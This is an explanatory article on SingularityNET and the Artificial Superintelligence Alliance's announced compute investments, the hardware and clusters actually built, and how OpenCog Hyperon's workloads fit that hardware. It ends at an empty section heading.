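# SingularityNET and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance: supercomputer and compute investments

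## The $53 million supercomputer announced in July 2024

SingularityNET is a blockchain-based AI project that aims to build artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to learn and reason across domains at about the human level. On July 23, 2024, it announced that it would spend an initial $53 million on computing hardware for that purpose. It belongs to the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, formed that year by AI and cryptocurrency organizations that have announced other computing projects. Most of the figures for these projects come from the organizations themselves, and an announced budget does not establish that the hardware was bought or is running.

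### SingularityNET and the alliance

Ben Goertzel, an American computer scientist with a doctorate in mathematics, founded SingularityNET in 2017 with David Hanson, whose company Hanson Robotics makes the humanoid robot Sophia. Goertzel is also a leading developer of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Its current version, OpenCog Hyperon, combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbols and rules that a program can reason over, an approach usually called neural-symbolic AI. Live Science's *New supercomputing network could lead to AGI, scientists hope* reported his earlier estimate of 2027 for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence.

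The project's first product was a marketplace where, according to Techopedia's *SingularityNET*, developers publish AI algorithms and applications for others to use. It runs on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly with no central owner, and it had its own cryptocurrency token, AGIX.

"Decentralized" describes that technical arrangement, but for Goertzel it is also a political aim. The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance summarizes his position as the view that AGI should be independent of any central entity, open to anyone, and not tied to the narrow goals of one corporation or country. Neither sense of the word determines who owns the physical machines. For example, a ledger can be stored on thousands of computers while a single company owns all the chips that do the AI work.

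SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol announced the alliance on March 27, 2024. Fetch.ai, based in Cambridge, builds AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Ocean Protocol makes tools for trading data. According to CoinDesk's *Three Decentralized Platforms to Merge AI Tokens, Create AI Alliance* (2024), the three wanted a decentralized alternative to AI projects controlled by large technology companies. They merged their tokens but remained separate legal entities (Antonovici, 2024).

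The alliance's founding press release, published by ITWeb Africa as *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), gave the three tokens a combined value of $7.6 billion. That figure was the market value of all holders' tokens, not a budget the alliance could spend on hardware.

AGIX holders voted in April to approve the merger. On July 1, AGIX and Ocean Protocol's token began to merge into Fetch.ai's token, FET, as the three members announced in *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Unveil Token with Migration dApp Tools Now Live* (2024). They planned to rename FET "ASI" later, short for artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. The alliance also uses "ASI" as a short name for itself and its products. Goertzel became the alliance's chief executive, and Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai became its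 chairman. CUDOS, a cloud computing provider, joined later in 2024. Ocean Protocol withdrew in October 2025, as The Block reported in *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

Such a group would want a supercomputer to train and run neural networks. A neural network is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, which a GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel, handles far faster than an ordinary processor. Lockwood recalls in *CLSAC talk track* that for years developers had only one way to get a significantly better language model, which was to give it more parameters and train it on more data. That took ever larger supercomputers with the newest GPUs, and the one that trained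 the model behind ChatGPT filled a building.

In a statement that Data Center Dynamics quoted, Goertzel said that SingularityNET's neural-symbolic methods reduce the need for data, processing and energy "somewhat" compared with standard deep neural networks, but that "the need for significant supercomputing facilities remains." The statement gives no figure for the reduction.

### The plan

SingularityNET described the $53 million as an initial investment, according to Kim's (2024) summary of the organization's announcement, *SingularityNET (AGIX) Invests $53M in AI Infrastructure to Propel AGI Development*. Half of it, $26.5 million, would pay for a first phase that included both what SingularityNET called the world's first modular supercomputer for decentralized AGI and the development of high-performance computing and AI data centers.

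It is less clear how the other $26.5 million would be spent. Kim writes that "additional resources" would go into movable computing containers, which could mean this money or further funding on top of the $53 million. In February 2025, *SingularityNET (AGIX)'s 2024 Report Highlights Advances in AI and AGI* (Morano, 2025) summarized the annual report as stating that SingularityNET "invested $53 million" during 2024 to establish the modular supercomputer. Unlike Kim, Morano describes the whole sum as already invested and assigns all of it to the supercomputer, but gives no spending breakdown to support either change. The summary is therefore weak evidence that the money had been spent.

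SingularityNET chose to build the supercomputer from ExaContainers, modular data centers made by the Dubai company Ecoblox. Each is built into a 20-foot shipping container that an operator can move and expand. Ecoblox advertises a maximum of 380 petaflops for a container full of Nvidia H100 chips, but the H100 is not among the chips SingularityNET named.

The claim to be "first" therefore rests on the machine's purpose, not its construction. Ecoblox was already offering the containers, and large operators build in a similar way. By July 2026, according to *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Ontiveros, 2026), entire data halls were arriving by truck, and some of the world's largest data centers were going up from factory-made parts.

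SingularityNET wanted containers partly because it planned to place them around the world, move them as needed, and use each one as a hub for a wider network of different kinds of computers. Software from SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol would connect the computers through AI agents. The planners intended to add technology later from two related projects: NuNet, which pools spare computing power from many owners, and HyperCycle, a network for transactions between AI programs. SingularityNET called the resulting installations "ASI Hyperon" nodes.

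The first phase was an ordinary purchase, in which one organization chose the chips, paid for them and decided where they went. The project would become decentralized in Goertzel's sense only in those later steps, and only if other people came to own nodes or have a say in how the machines were used. SingularityNET spoke of node holders taking part as stakeholders, but accounts of the announcement give no rules for this, such as who could run a container or who would decide which jobs came first.

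### The hardware

SingularityNET named products from three chip makers, along with servers from Asus and Gigabyte. The list below follows Data Center Dynamics. Live Science mixes up the products, placing Nvidia's H200 chips inside Tenstorrent's racks.

| Product | Maker | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| L40S | Nvidia | A data center GPU for inference, graphics and smaller training jobs |
| H200 | Nvidia | A more powerful GPU with a large, fast memory, for training and running large models |
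| GB200 | Nvidia | Two GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation joined to one general-purpose processor (CPU) |
| Instinct | AMD | A family of data center GPUs that compete with Nvidia's |
| Genoa | AMD | A generation of server CPUs, which run general software and feed work to the GPUs |
| Wormhole | Tenstorrent | An AI accelerator, a chip for neural-network arithmetic that is not a GPU |

SingularityNET gave no model number for the AMD Instinct chips, which vary greatly in price and power across the product line. Data Center Dynamics also calls Genoa a GPU, which would make the machine appear to have more AI chips than the list supports.

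SingularityNET presented the items as recent purchases, which could include orders not yet delivered. Nvidia had unveiled the GB200 only that March. SingularityNET representatives told Live Science that the completion date depended on suppliers' deliveries, so at least part of the equipment had evidently not arrived.

Tenstorrent is a Toronto chip company led by Jim Keller, and its processors combine AI accelerators with its own CPU designs. Keller praised the project warmly in the July announcement, but he had an interest in it as a supplier. A separate Tenstorrent announcement described a three-phase partnership. First, SingularityNET would use racks of Wormhole chips and their successor, Blackhole, to train neural networks and run language models. Next, the partners would try Blackhole in robots and other autonomous devices. Last, they would design new chips together for AGI. Tenstorrent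 said the first phase was under way but did not give the number of racks.

Goertzel told Live Science that the new hardware was "purpose-built to implement OpenCog Hyperon and its AGI ecosystem environment." "Purpose-built" can fairly describe how SingularityNET planned to select and connect the parts, but every product on the July list was a commercial part available to any buyer. Chips made specifically for AGI belonged to the last phase of the Tenstorrent partnership. SingularityNET also intended to use the machine to train conventional neural networks and large language models, not only to run Hyperon.

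### Timetable and access

Company representatives told Live Science that the first supercomputer would start to come online in September 2024 and that work would finish by the end of 2024 or early 2025. On September 30, Kim (2024) summarized SingularityNET's half-year report in *SingularityNET (AGIX) Reports Major Developments in H1 2024*, which described the first phase as still "expected to come online by the end of 2024 or early 2025." Either the September start had been delayed, or the report gave only the date for the complete first phase. Kim's summary does not mention any machine already switched on.

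In SingularityNET's plan, outside users would spend tokens, which are units of cryptocurrency, for access to the supercomputer, and could then work with shared data sets or add to them. Live Science compares these tokens to the ones that players once bought to use arcade machines. The same article mentions that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, but those are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, and are unrelated to cryptocurrency.

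SingularityNET also hoped that this arrangement would give the newly merged cryptocurrency, FET, a use apart from speculation, since holders could spend it on computing time. The July announcement came three weeks after the merger began. The alliance's members had a direct interest in making the token useful because they had converted holdings, including their foundations' treasuries, into FET. The announcement was therefore addressed to token holders as well as AI researchers, though this does not count against the research aim.

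The published accounts include no hourly price for computing. They also include no plan for dividing the machine between SingularityNET's own research and paying users, which would compete for the same chips.

### What SingularityNET left out

"Precise details of the deployment were not shared," Data Center Dynamics noted. Four gaps matter most.

The obvious omission is the number of GPUs. Without it, a list of six products could describe a few test machines of each type or several large clusters, and readers can't work out how much computation the system could do.

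SingularityNET also did not name a site. A container is easy to move, but it needs land, cooling and a fast network connection at each location, and each move takes the machine out of service.

Racks of AI chips also draw far more power than ordinary servers, and an operator has to secure the electricity supply before it can use the hardware.

The last missing detail is where the money came from. SingularityNET could have drawn on cash, investors, loans or its token holdings. Tokens are a less reliable source because a budget that depends on selling FET shrinks when its price falls, and crypto prices can change a lot in the months between order and delivery.

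Publishing such details is not unusual. One day before SingularityNET's announcement, the San Diego Supercomputer Center reported an addition to its Expanse supercomputer that cost a tenth as much. Bruch (2024), in *NSF Awards $5.3M Supplement to SDSC to Increase Expanse's AI Capabilities*, names the funder (the U.S. National Science Foundation), the machine and its host, the server model, and the number of GPUs (136 Nvidia H100s, four in each of 34 servers).

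That award allows a rough estimate of what SingularityNET could afford. At the same cost per GPU, $26.5 million would buy 680 H100s and the full $53 million would buy 1,360. The real number could be much lower or higher. San Diego was adding to an existing supercomputer, while SingularityNET also had to pay for containers and data centers, which would lower the count. Buying mostly L40S cards, which are much cheaper than H100s but less powerful, would raise it.

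## The alliance's wider compute plans and what was built

SingularityNET's $53 million was the smaller of two computing budgets that founding members of the alliance announced in 2024. Fetch.ai had announced the larger one in March. The alliance later added the two together and admitted a cloud computing company, and by 2025 an investment firm was quoting an even higher total. In December 2025, SingularityNET's own computing company announced its first working cluster, housed in another firm's data center in Sweden.

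### Fetch Compute

Fetch.ai launched Fetch Compute on March 5, 2024, three weeks before the alliance existed. *Fetch.ai Secures Advanced GPUs Following $100 Million Infrastructure Investment* (2024) describes a $100 million project to give the company's developers and users access to Nvidia H200, H100 and A100 GPUs. The money would come from the Fetch Ecosystem Fund. Fetch.ai did not say whether that fund held cash or FET, so the budget may have depended on the token's price.

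People would get access by staking FET, which means locking up tokens as a deposit that helps secure a blockchain, usually for a reward. From March 7, stakers would earn Fetch Compute Credits, which they could spend on GPU time. Fetch.ai's users would keep their tokens, while users under SingularityNET's later plan would spend theirs. Both plans gave people a reason to hold FET.

The credits started two days after the announcement, but Fetch.ai did not say when the GPUs would be deployed, how many there would be, or where. The headline suggests a completed purchase, but in the text below it, Fetch Compute "will deploy" the chips. The announcement is good evidence of a budget and a reward scheme, but weak evidence that Fetch.ai had bought anything yet.

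### CUDOS and other people's GPUs

On September 11, 2024, the alliance next proposed to admit CUDOS as a fourth member (*Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Proposes Addition of Cloud Compute Infrastructure Provider CUDOS*, 2024). This step added no hardware budget. CUDOS is the blockchain arm of CUDO, a British cloud computing business that also trades as CUDO Compute. The two names are easy to confuse, and both come up again in the Swedish project.

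According to the proposal, CUDOS would give the alliance access to "thousands of the latest AI GPUs," including the GB200. The GPUs came from what the alliance called a global network of independently operated suppliers, so CUDOS acted largely as a broker.

A company that owns GPUs pays for them up front, decides what they run, and loses money while they sit idle. A broker finds customers for machines that belong to someone else. It can advertise many GPUs with little capital, but their owners can rent them to other people or withdraw them, and the customer pays for every hour. The total number of GPUs advertised can also be misleading, because training a large model usually takes many chips in one place with fast connections between them, and a thousand GPUs spread across dozens of suppliers can't easily do that job.

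When the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance announced the result of the vote, Goertzel similarly said the merger would make it easier for hardware providers to join the network and for the owners of AI agents to get "matched with appropriate compute hardware."

The alliance also claimed that customers could rent H100s through CUDOS for about half of what Amazon charged, and that this amplified the effect of its members' hardware investment. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because lower rental prices let a company rent more computing time but don't lower the price of the chips it buys. The alliance did not publish the hourly rates behind the comparison.

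Holders of both tokens voted between September 19 and 24, and the alliance announced on September 27 that they had accepted CUDOS, without giving a tally. The terms were as follows:

- The basic rate, which used average prices over 30 days, was 112.427 CUDOS tokens for one FET.
- A 5% fee raised this to 118.344 (112.427 divided by 0.95). The alliance would keep the fee for marketing, research, legal work and other merger costs.
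- Ordinary holders would receive their FET over three months, and the CUDOS treasury over ten.
- Converting all 10 billion CUDOS tokens at the basic rate would create about 88.9 million new FET. That is roughly 3.3% of the resulting supply, which The Defiant's *AI-Focused ASI Alliance Aims To Onboard Cudos As Fourth Member* put at 2.72 billion.

Under these terms, the alliance issued new tokens to CUDOS holders and gained a business relationship with a cloud provider, but it received no GPUs. By October 28, according to DePIN Hub's *CUDOS Completes Merger with ASI Alliance, Token Migration Successful* (2024), Fetch.ai's blockchain had taken over all CUDOS balances and 30 CUDOS validators, bringing its total to 91 validators. Validators are computers that check and record a blockchain's transactions. They don't train or run AI models, so the new validators did not add to the supply of GPUs.

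### From $153 million to "over $200 million"

In the CUDOS proposal, the alliance wrote that Fetch.ai and SingularityNET had "announced a combined investment of $153 million in GPU hardware." The total equals Fetch.ai's $100 million plus SingularityNET's $53 million, but the two organizations had announced these budgets separately, more than four months apart, and Fetch.ai announced its budget before the alliance existed. "GPU hardware" is also too narrow a description, because SingularityNET's share had to pay for data center development too.

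A year later the figure had grown. On September 16, 2025, 21Shares, a Swiss firm that sells exchange-traded cryptocurrency products, listed one that follows the price of FET. In the product's factsheet, 21Shares (2025) credits the alliance with having "secured over $200 million in dedicated AI computing infrastructure" and with creating the world's largest decentralized AI compute network.

The factsheet doesn't break down the $200 million, so at least $47 million is unexplained. Part of it could be new spending. 21Shares may also have counted equipment available through CUDOS, since it describes a network that combines "enterprise-grade data centers with community-contributed resources." If so, some of the $200 million would be the value of other people's machines. 21Shares also cites 524 validator nodes as a strength of the computing network but doesn't name the blockchains they serve.

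21Shares had a commercial interest, since it charges a 2.5% fee on the product, and the small print describes the factsheet as an advertisement. In the more sober list of risk factors, 21Shares warns that decentralized agents cannot yet match the scale, speed or infrastructure of companies like OpenAI and Google. It adds that the AI work happens outside the blockchain, so users have to trust whoever does it and have few technical means of checking it.

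Over 18 months, the wording changed from chips that Fetch.ai "will deploy" to infrastructure that the alliance had "secured." None of the documents that quote the totals includes a GPU count or a record of delivery.

### The cluster in Sweden

SingularityNET put its hardware business into a for-profit company, Singularity Compute. On September 2, Harme (2025) reported in *Joe Honan appointed Chief Executive Officer of Singularity Compute* that the company's new head had more than 25 years of experience in executive management. Honan was to support AGI research and turn the company into a business that earned its own revenue. These goals can conflict, because a GPU running an AGI experiment is not available to a paying customer.

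The first documented site followed within the month, when Conapto (2025), a Swedish data center operator, announced a multi-year hosting agreement with CUDO Compute on September 30. Conapto presented the agreement as powering SingularityNET's AI expansion. CUDO would install GPUs, including Nvidia's H200 and L40S, at Conapto's renewable-powered facilities in Stockholm. Conapto said the GPUs were for inference. Both chips were on SingularityNET's July 2024 list.

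Nine days later, on October 9, the Ocean Protocol Foundation, a founding member, withdrew its directors and resigned from the alliance, "effective immediately." The Block reported that it wanted independent control of its token's economics. Its token could again trade separately from FET. Forkast adds that Ocean publicly blamed pressure from Fetch.ai, but sees a deeper cause in the difficulty of reconciling the members' different software and technical philosophies.

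Ocean had contributed nothing to the $153 million, so its departure did not reduce the announced hardware budgets. The departure did affect the design, because SingularityNET had planned in 2024 to connect its containers partly with Ocean's software.

On December 2, SiliconANGLE's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance members launch first cloud GPU cluster* (2025) reported that phase one of the Swedish cluster was "now up and running." In its own release, Singularity Compute (2025) called Sweden its first deployment and said that early customers were already joining. Customers could rent whole physical servers ("bare metal") or virtual machines (software-defined shares of a server), or send requests to a model that was already running.

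This is the best evidence that any of the alliance's announced computing plans led to working machines, but it comes mostly from the companies involved. Conapto had independently confirmed the hosting agreement, though not the number of servers that arrived, and SiliconANGLE's article closely follows the companies' announcement.

Singularity Compute published no GPU count, power capacity or cost for the cluster, and a search found no public record of a GPU count. The cluster's size is therefore unclear, since the term can mean a few dozen chips or tens of thousands. It is also unclear who paid for it. Singularity Compute calls the cluster its own, but CUDO signed the hosting agreement, was to install the GPUs, and now operates them.

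SiliconANGLE describes decentralized AI services as services that nobody owns and that run on a community-owned network. The hardware in Stockholm does not fit that description, because one company operates it inside another company's building. ASI:Chain, the shared blockchain on which the alliance wants to coordinate AI programs, was less advanced than the hardware. Forkast reports that it was still at the "DevNet" stage, a test network for developers, and considers this a substantial risk for anyone who would rely on the chain for real workloads.

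### ASI:Cloud

Most customers would reach the Swedish GPUs through ASI:Cloud, an online service that Singularity Compute developed with CUDOS. The service left beta on December 17, 2025. According to the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's *ASI:Cloud Exits Beta And Starts Delivering Enterprise-Grade AI Workloads* (2025), SingularityNET supplies the AI software behind the service and optimizes the models, while CUDOS runs the computing infrastructure.

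At launch the service offered models including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Anyone can download and run these three, so the alliance did not have to train them. Developers could switch from OpenAI with little effort because ASI:Cloud accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

Prices started at $0.07 per million input tokens, the units of text that a user sends to the model. Customers could sign in with a cryptocurrency wallet and did not have to prove their identity. They could pay in FET or in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Payment in ordinary money was "coming soon." Accepting FET gave its holders something like the use that SingularityNET had promised in 2024, although customers who paid in stablecoins needed no FET.

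The alliance compared its price of $0.07 per million input tokens with the $3.90 to $6.98 an hour that it said Amazon and Microsoft typically charge for an H100. At the alliance's price, a GPU would have to process about 56 million input tokens an hour to bring in $3.90, and about 100 million to bring in $6.98. Whether that is a good price for the customer depends on the model, how busy the GPU is, and the price of output tokens, which the announcement doesn't include. A fair test would compare ASI:Cloud with other services that run the same models and charge by the token.

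### The 2024 plan and the Swedish cluster

The cluster differs from the machine of July 2024 in more than its date.

| | Plan of July 2024 | Sweden, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | First machines in September 2024, completion by early 2025 | Phase one running by December 2, 2025 |
| Housing | 20-foot Ecoblox containers | Space in Conapto's data center |
| Location | Sites around the world, with containers that could move | One fixed site, with more planned |
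| Named chips | Six product lines from Nvidia, AMD and Tenstorrent | Nvidia H200 and L40S |
| Main purpose | AGI research and the training of large models | Rental to customers, mainly for inference |
| Number of GPUs | Not published | Not published |

If the Swedish cluster is the successor to the 2024 supercomputer, it started about 15 months late. But SingularityNET has not called it a successor. The two could be separate projects, and the 2024 project may have produced hardware that SingularityNET never publicized.

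The container was a central part of the original plan, but a search found only announcements from 2024 and no public record that Ecoblox delivered it. Singularity Compute calls Sweden its "first deployment", which suggests that the company was not running a container before then. SingularityNET could still have received one itself or bought other machines for its researchers.

Renting space was probably more practical, because a company like Conapto already has the power, cooling and network connections that SingularityNET would have had to arrange separately at every container site. But it meant giving up the feature that had made the 2024 design unusual, a set of movable nodes that different people might one day own.

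The change of purpose matters more for the original aim, because the 2024 machine was supposed to serve Goertzel's AGI research first. Singularity Compute's customers can use the Swedish GPUs for training and research. The company lists the alliance's own projects among the intended users but has not published how much of the cluster those projects get.

Singularity Compute said in December 2025 that it would add hardware and new locations as demand grew. Several searches found no public record of a second phase.

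### The AlphaTON deal

The largest GPU purchase connected to the alliance is by an outside company, AlphaTON Capital. The Nasdaq-listed company had moved from biotechnology into cryptocurrency linked to the messaging app Telegram. On November 26, 2025, it announced agreements to acquire more than 1,000 Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) GPUs.

insideHPC's *AlphaTON Capital in Agreement with atNorth for Data Center in Sweden* (2025) covered AlphaTON's contract for 2.2 megawatts of power to house GPUs, with the possibility of expanding to 4.3. AlphaTON said that 2.2 megawatts would support more than 2,000 GPUs and 4.3 megawatts more than 4,000. These figures are the site's capacity, not the number of GPUs AlphaTON had. atNorth's site is separate from the Conapto site in Stockholm that houses Singularity Compute's cluster.

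In January, AlphaTON Capital (2026) announced that it had replaced the B200 order with a smaller one, a $46 million agreement for 576 of the newer B300 chips. The price is about $80,000 per GPU, which may include servers and other equipment. AlphaTON had paid $4 million and would pay another $9.3 million in installments. The remaining $32.7 million was non-recourse debt, meaning that if the project fails, the lenders can claim the project's assets but not the company's other assets. AlphaTON expected delivery in February and full operation in March. At the time, it had only pilot installations in progress, with 32 GPUs in total.

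The alliance's part in this is small. CUDO Compute and SNET Energy Ltd would provide managed services. "SNET" is a common abbreviation of SingularityNET, but AlphaTON did not say who owns SNET Energy, and the name alone does not establish a connection. AlphaTON would own the chips and planned to use them for Cocoon, Telegram's confidential computing network, which is meant to hide a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. The 576 GPUs therefore do not count as the alliance's own hardware, and AlphaTON did not mention using them for AGI research.

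Vertical Data, which arranges financing for GPU purchases, later announced a $43 million agreement with AlphaTON for a B300 cluster and named SNET Energy UK Ltd as the deal's originator. It expected to close the deal in the second quarter of 2026. The agreement could cover a second cluster or the January purchase on new terms.

The 576-GPU cluster in Sweden missed its March date. AlphaTON renamed itself Alpha Compute, and Quartr's *Alpha Compute Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) shows the cluster still under construction on July 16, 2026, with a new target of the third quarter. A different cluster, ALPHA-01, was already running and had a two-year contract worth $32.2 million. In Webull's *Full Transcript* of the earnings call, the company cautioned that its figures for contracted and projected revenue were only estimates. A search found no public record that the Swedish cluster was later completed.

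## What Hyperon and the alliance's language models need from the hardware

Goertzel called the 2024 hardware "purpose-built" for OpenCog Hyperon, but it suits Hyperon's neural networks better than searches of its store of explicit knowledge. The searches mostly need memory, while the networks mostly need arithmetic, and nearly all the chips on the July 2024 list are better at arithmetic. The chips also suit the alliance's own language models, although the alliance has published very little about how it trained them.

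### The Atomspace and MeTTa

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the software as a mostly from-scratch rewrite of the older OpenCog, which was too slow and too hard to use at large scale. Its central component is the Atomspace, a shared store of knowledge structured as a graph, which is a set of items and the links between them. A link in an ordinary graph joins two items, but a link in the Atomspace can join any number of items and can also point to other links. The statement "Plato is human" can therefore be part of a larger one, such as "Socrates believes that Plato is human." Hyperon's developers call both items and links "atoms."

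Hyperon's developers also wrote a programming language for the Atomspace, called MeTTa. A MeTTa program is itself made of atoms in the graph, and running it can add, remove or rewrite other atoms, including its own code. They want this because they hope an AGI will eventually improve its own program.

A developer can connect an outside neural network, such as a large language model, to the graph by wrapping it so that a MeTTa program can query it as if it were part of the Atomspace. Goertzel's late-2025 whitepaper adds a component called QuantiMORK, which would store a network's numbers inside the graph itself, according to Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*.

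The ASI Alliance released Hyperon Alpha 1, an early version for developers, in November 2025. In the release, it wrote that "sparse, pattern-heavy tasks are fast today" and that later modules would speed up "denser workloads." Sparse tasks use a few scattered pieces of data at each step, while dense ones, such as neural-network arithmetic, use nearly all of the data.

### A small example

The four Atomspace entries below extend an example from the 2023 paper. The last is a rule in which `$x` can stand for anything.

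```
(Fact (Human Plato))
(Fact (Human Socrates))
(Fact (Robot Sophia))
(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))
```

This query asks what follows from the facts and the rule together:

```
! (match &self (, (Implies $a $b) (Fact $a)) (Inferred $b))
```

Hyperon could answer it in three steps:

1. It looks for an entry that starts with `Implies` and finds the rule. Now `$a` stands for `(Human $x)` and `$b` for `(Mortal $x)`.
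2. It looks for facts of the form `(Fact (Human $x))`. The entries for Plato and Socrates match. Sophia's doesn't, because `Robot` and `Human` are different symbols.
3. It puts each matching name into `(Mortal $x)` and returns `(Inferred (Mortal Plato))` and `(Inferred (Mortal Socrates))`.

In these steps, the program compares symbols and follows references from one entry to another, without multiplying anything. This takes almost no time with four entries. With a billion, the next entry could be anywhere in memory, and the program often can't look for it until it has finished the current step. A modern processor can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one item from main memory, so it may spend most of its time waiting for data.

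The number of searches can also grow quickly. Adam Vandervorst, one of the paper's co-authors, notes that when one query contains another, Hyperon runs the inner query again for every result of the outer one unless a compiler finds a shortcut. Three nested queries with 1,000 matches each could produce a billion combinations.

### Memory for the graph

Computers usually reduce this waiting with a cache, a small, fast memory for data that the program will probably need next. This is usually data the program used recently, or data stored near it. André Senna, who led the design of Hyperon's Distributed Atomspace, writes in the 2023 paper that Atomspace searches don't follow those patterns, so the caching in ordinary databases performs badly. The Distributed Atomspace is meant to use patterns in the graph to decide which atoms to keep close by, and it spreads the rest over several machines.

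Senna's team tested a prototype with 300 million atoms on five servers, four of which ran ordinary database software. Senna called the response times "encouraging" but gave no figures. The description of the test doesn't mention GPUs.

A newer engine, MORK, is supposed to make the graph much faster. *About MORK (MORKL and MM2)*, on Hyperon's forum, describes it as an "in-RAM processing engine", meaning it keeps the graph in main memory. In *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, the developers aim to handle more than a billion atoms on one high-end workstation and to use all 128 cores of a test machine efficiently. They list using GPUs, other accelerators or multiple machines only as possible later work.

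Those are still goals. The only figures for MORK's capacity come from an interview with the SingularityNET researcher Igor Malovytsia, reposted by MEXC as *Tasks that once would have taken millions of years can become feasible* (2025). The interviewer credits Malovytsia with raising the amount of data MORK can process from 100 gigabytes to 4 terabytes, by keeping data on disk, and with cutting its memory needs a hundredfold. Malovytsia explains the method and doesn't dispute the figures, but gives no test conditions. If the figures are right, Hyperon needs less RAM than its design suggests but depends more on fast disks.

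### Arithmetic for the neural networks

Training a neural network, by contrast, involves multiplying large grids of numbers at each step, and a GPU can do most of the multiplications at the same time. When many GPUs train one model, they have to exchange results at every step, so slow connections leave them idle. For example, Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* reports that training one model, PSI-32B, used 192 H100 GPUs in 24 linked servers.

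Chip researchers have measured both kinds of work on the same hardware, though none tested Hyperon. *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) examined a neural-symbolic model called NVSA on a GPU. The model's symbolic steps typically used less than 10% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity but about 90% of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read and write data. Moving data took around half of the total time, mostly in transfers from the CPU to the GPU.

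*NSFlow* (2025) adds that symbolic steps accounted for 87% of NVSA's running time but only 19% of its arithmetic. If the neural steps made up the rest, a symbolic operation took on average nearly 30 times as long as a neural one. *CogSys* (2025) similarly found that, on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, memory limited the symbolic parts of such programs, while arithmetic limited the neural parts.

Hyperon might do even worse than NVSA on a GPU. Its pattern matching jumps around the graph, whereas NVSA's symbolic steps work on long lists of numbers, which a GPU can at least read in order.

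QuantiMORK is meant to avoid the transfer problem. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025) describes it as removing the delays in switching between symbolic and neural processing. That would be valuable if Hyperon loses as much time to transfers as NVSA does, but the article includes no timings.

### Matching the chips to the work

Each product on the July 2024 list could have a place in a Hyperon system:

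| Product | Work it suits | Likely use with Hyperon |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Genoa | Programs with many branches and a lot of main memory | The Atomspace, MeTTa and MORK |
| Nvidia L40S | Running small and medium-sized neural networks | Networks attached to the graph |
| Nvidia H200 | Training and running large neural networks | Large language models, attached or separate |
| Nvidia GB200 | Training and running the largest networks | Mainly neural networks; its CPU could also run the graph |
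| AMD Instinct | Training and running large neural networks | The same as the H200 |
| Tenstorrent Wormhole | Neural-network arithmetic | Training and running attached networks |

AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE* is direct evidence that Instinct chips can train a language model. It describes a 16-billion-parameter model that the company trained on them from scratch.

Five of the six products are mainly for neural networks, and only Genoa is mainly for the kind of work in the Plato example. Hyperon wouldn't necessarily have been short of CPUs, because GPU servers contain them too. But the accounts of the purchase don't give the amount of main memory, which may matter more to the Atomspace than the choice of GPU.

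The closest thing to a hardware specification is a supercomputer sketched in *ActPC-Geom* (Goertzel, 2025), published six months after the announcement. The machine would run the paper's proposed method for training neural networks faster alongside symbolic programs. Each server would have perhaps two to four CPUs for symbolic rewriting and four to eight GPUs for the neural networks, with intermediate results in shared memory and fast links between servers. Goertzel calls the approach speculative and reports no test of the machine. Still, the design is similar to an ordinary AI server, so it supports buying a mixture of commercial CPUs and GPUs.

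It fits less well with containers scattered around the world. In Goertzel's sketch, the system might choose between candidate results every few tens of microseconds or milliseconds. Light in an optical fiber travels about 2 kilometers in 10 microseconds and 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so containers on different continents could not share the same fast loop. Goertzel accepts that a decentralized version would be more complicated, and suggests keeping the fast-changing parts local while a slowly updated model spans the network.

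Hyperon's developers did have a purpose-built chip in mind. The 2023 paper mentions an early-stage project by the companies Simuli and TrueAGI to put an Atomspace and its pattern matching directly on a chip, but that chip was not on the July list.

Such a chip could use far less energy than a GPU. *REASON* (2026) presents a design for a custom neural-symbolic accelerator that was on average 681 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia RTX GPU across ten reasoning tasks. That result does not carry over to Hyperon, which has its own algorithms, but it suggests that GPUs are a poor long-term choice for symbolic work.

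### Does Hyperon need less computing?

Goertzel claimed only that neural-symbolic methods need "somewhat" less data, processing and energy. The savings could come from storing knowledge as explicit rules. A neural network needs many examples to learn that humans are mortal, and changing what it has learned may take more training. In the Atomspace, the rule is a single entry that applies immediately to every human in the graph, and a developer can correct it by editing that entry.

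Goertzel's view that they still need a supercomputer is also reasonable. Hyperon uses neural networks, which take computing power to train and run. Alexey Potapov, one of Hyperon's main developers, writes in the 2023 paper that the graph must also grow to hold at least as much information as large language models take in.

Live Science cites a figure of 13 trillion tokens for the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4. If every ten tokens became one atom and each atom took 100 bytes, the graph would fill 130 terabytes, over 30 times the 4 terabytes in the Malovytsia interview. Both assumptions are guesses, and a graph that removed repetition could be much smaller. A 130-terabyte graph would need many servers with large memories, but not necessarily many GPUs.

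To test Goertzel's claim, researchers would have to bring Hyperon and a conventional neural network to the same accuracy on the same task, then compare the data, computing time and energy each used. Searches found no such test. The chip studies compare hardware on neural-symbolic programs and don't test whether a conventional network could do the same job with fewer resources.

The NVSA figures also show that "less processing" is ambiguous. A program can do less arithmetic and still take longer to run if it spends most of its time waiting for memory. A fair comparison would have to measure time and energy as well as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs).

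### ASI-1 Mini and later models

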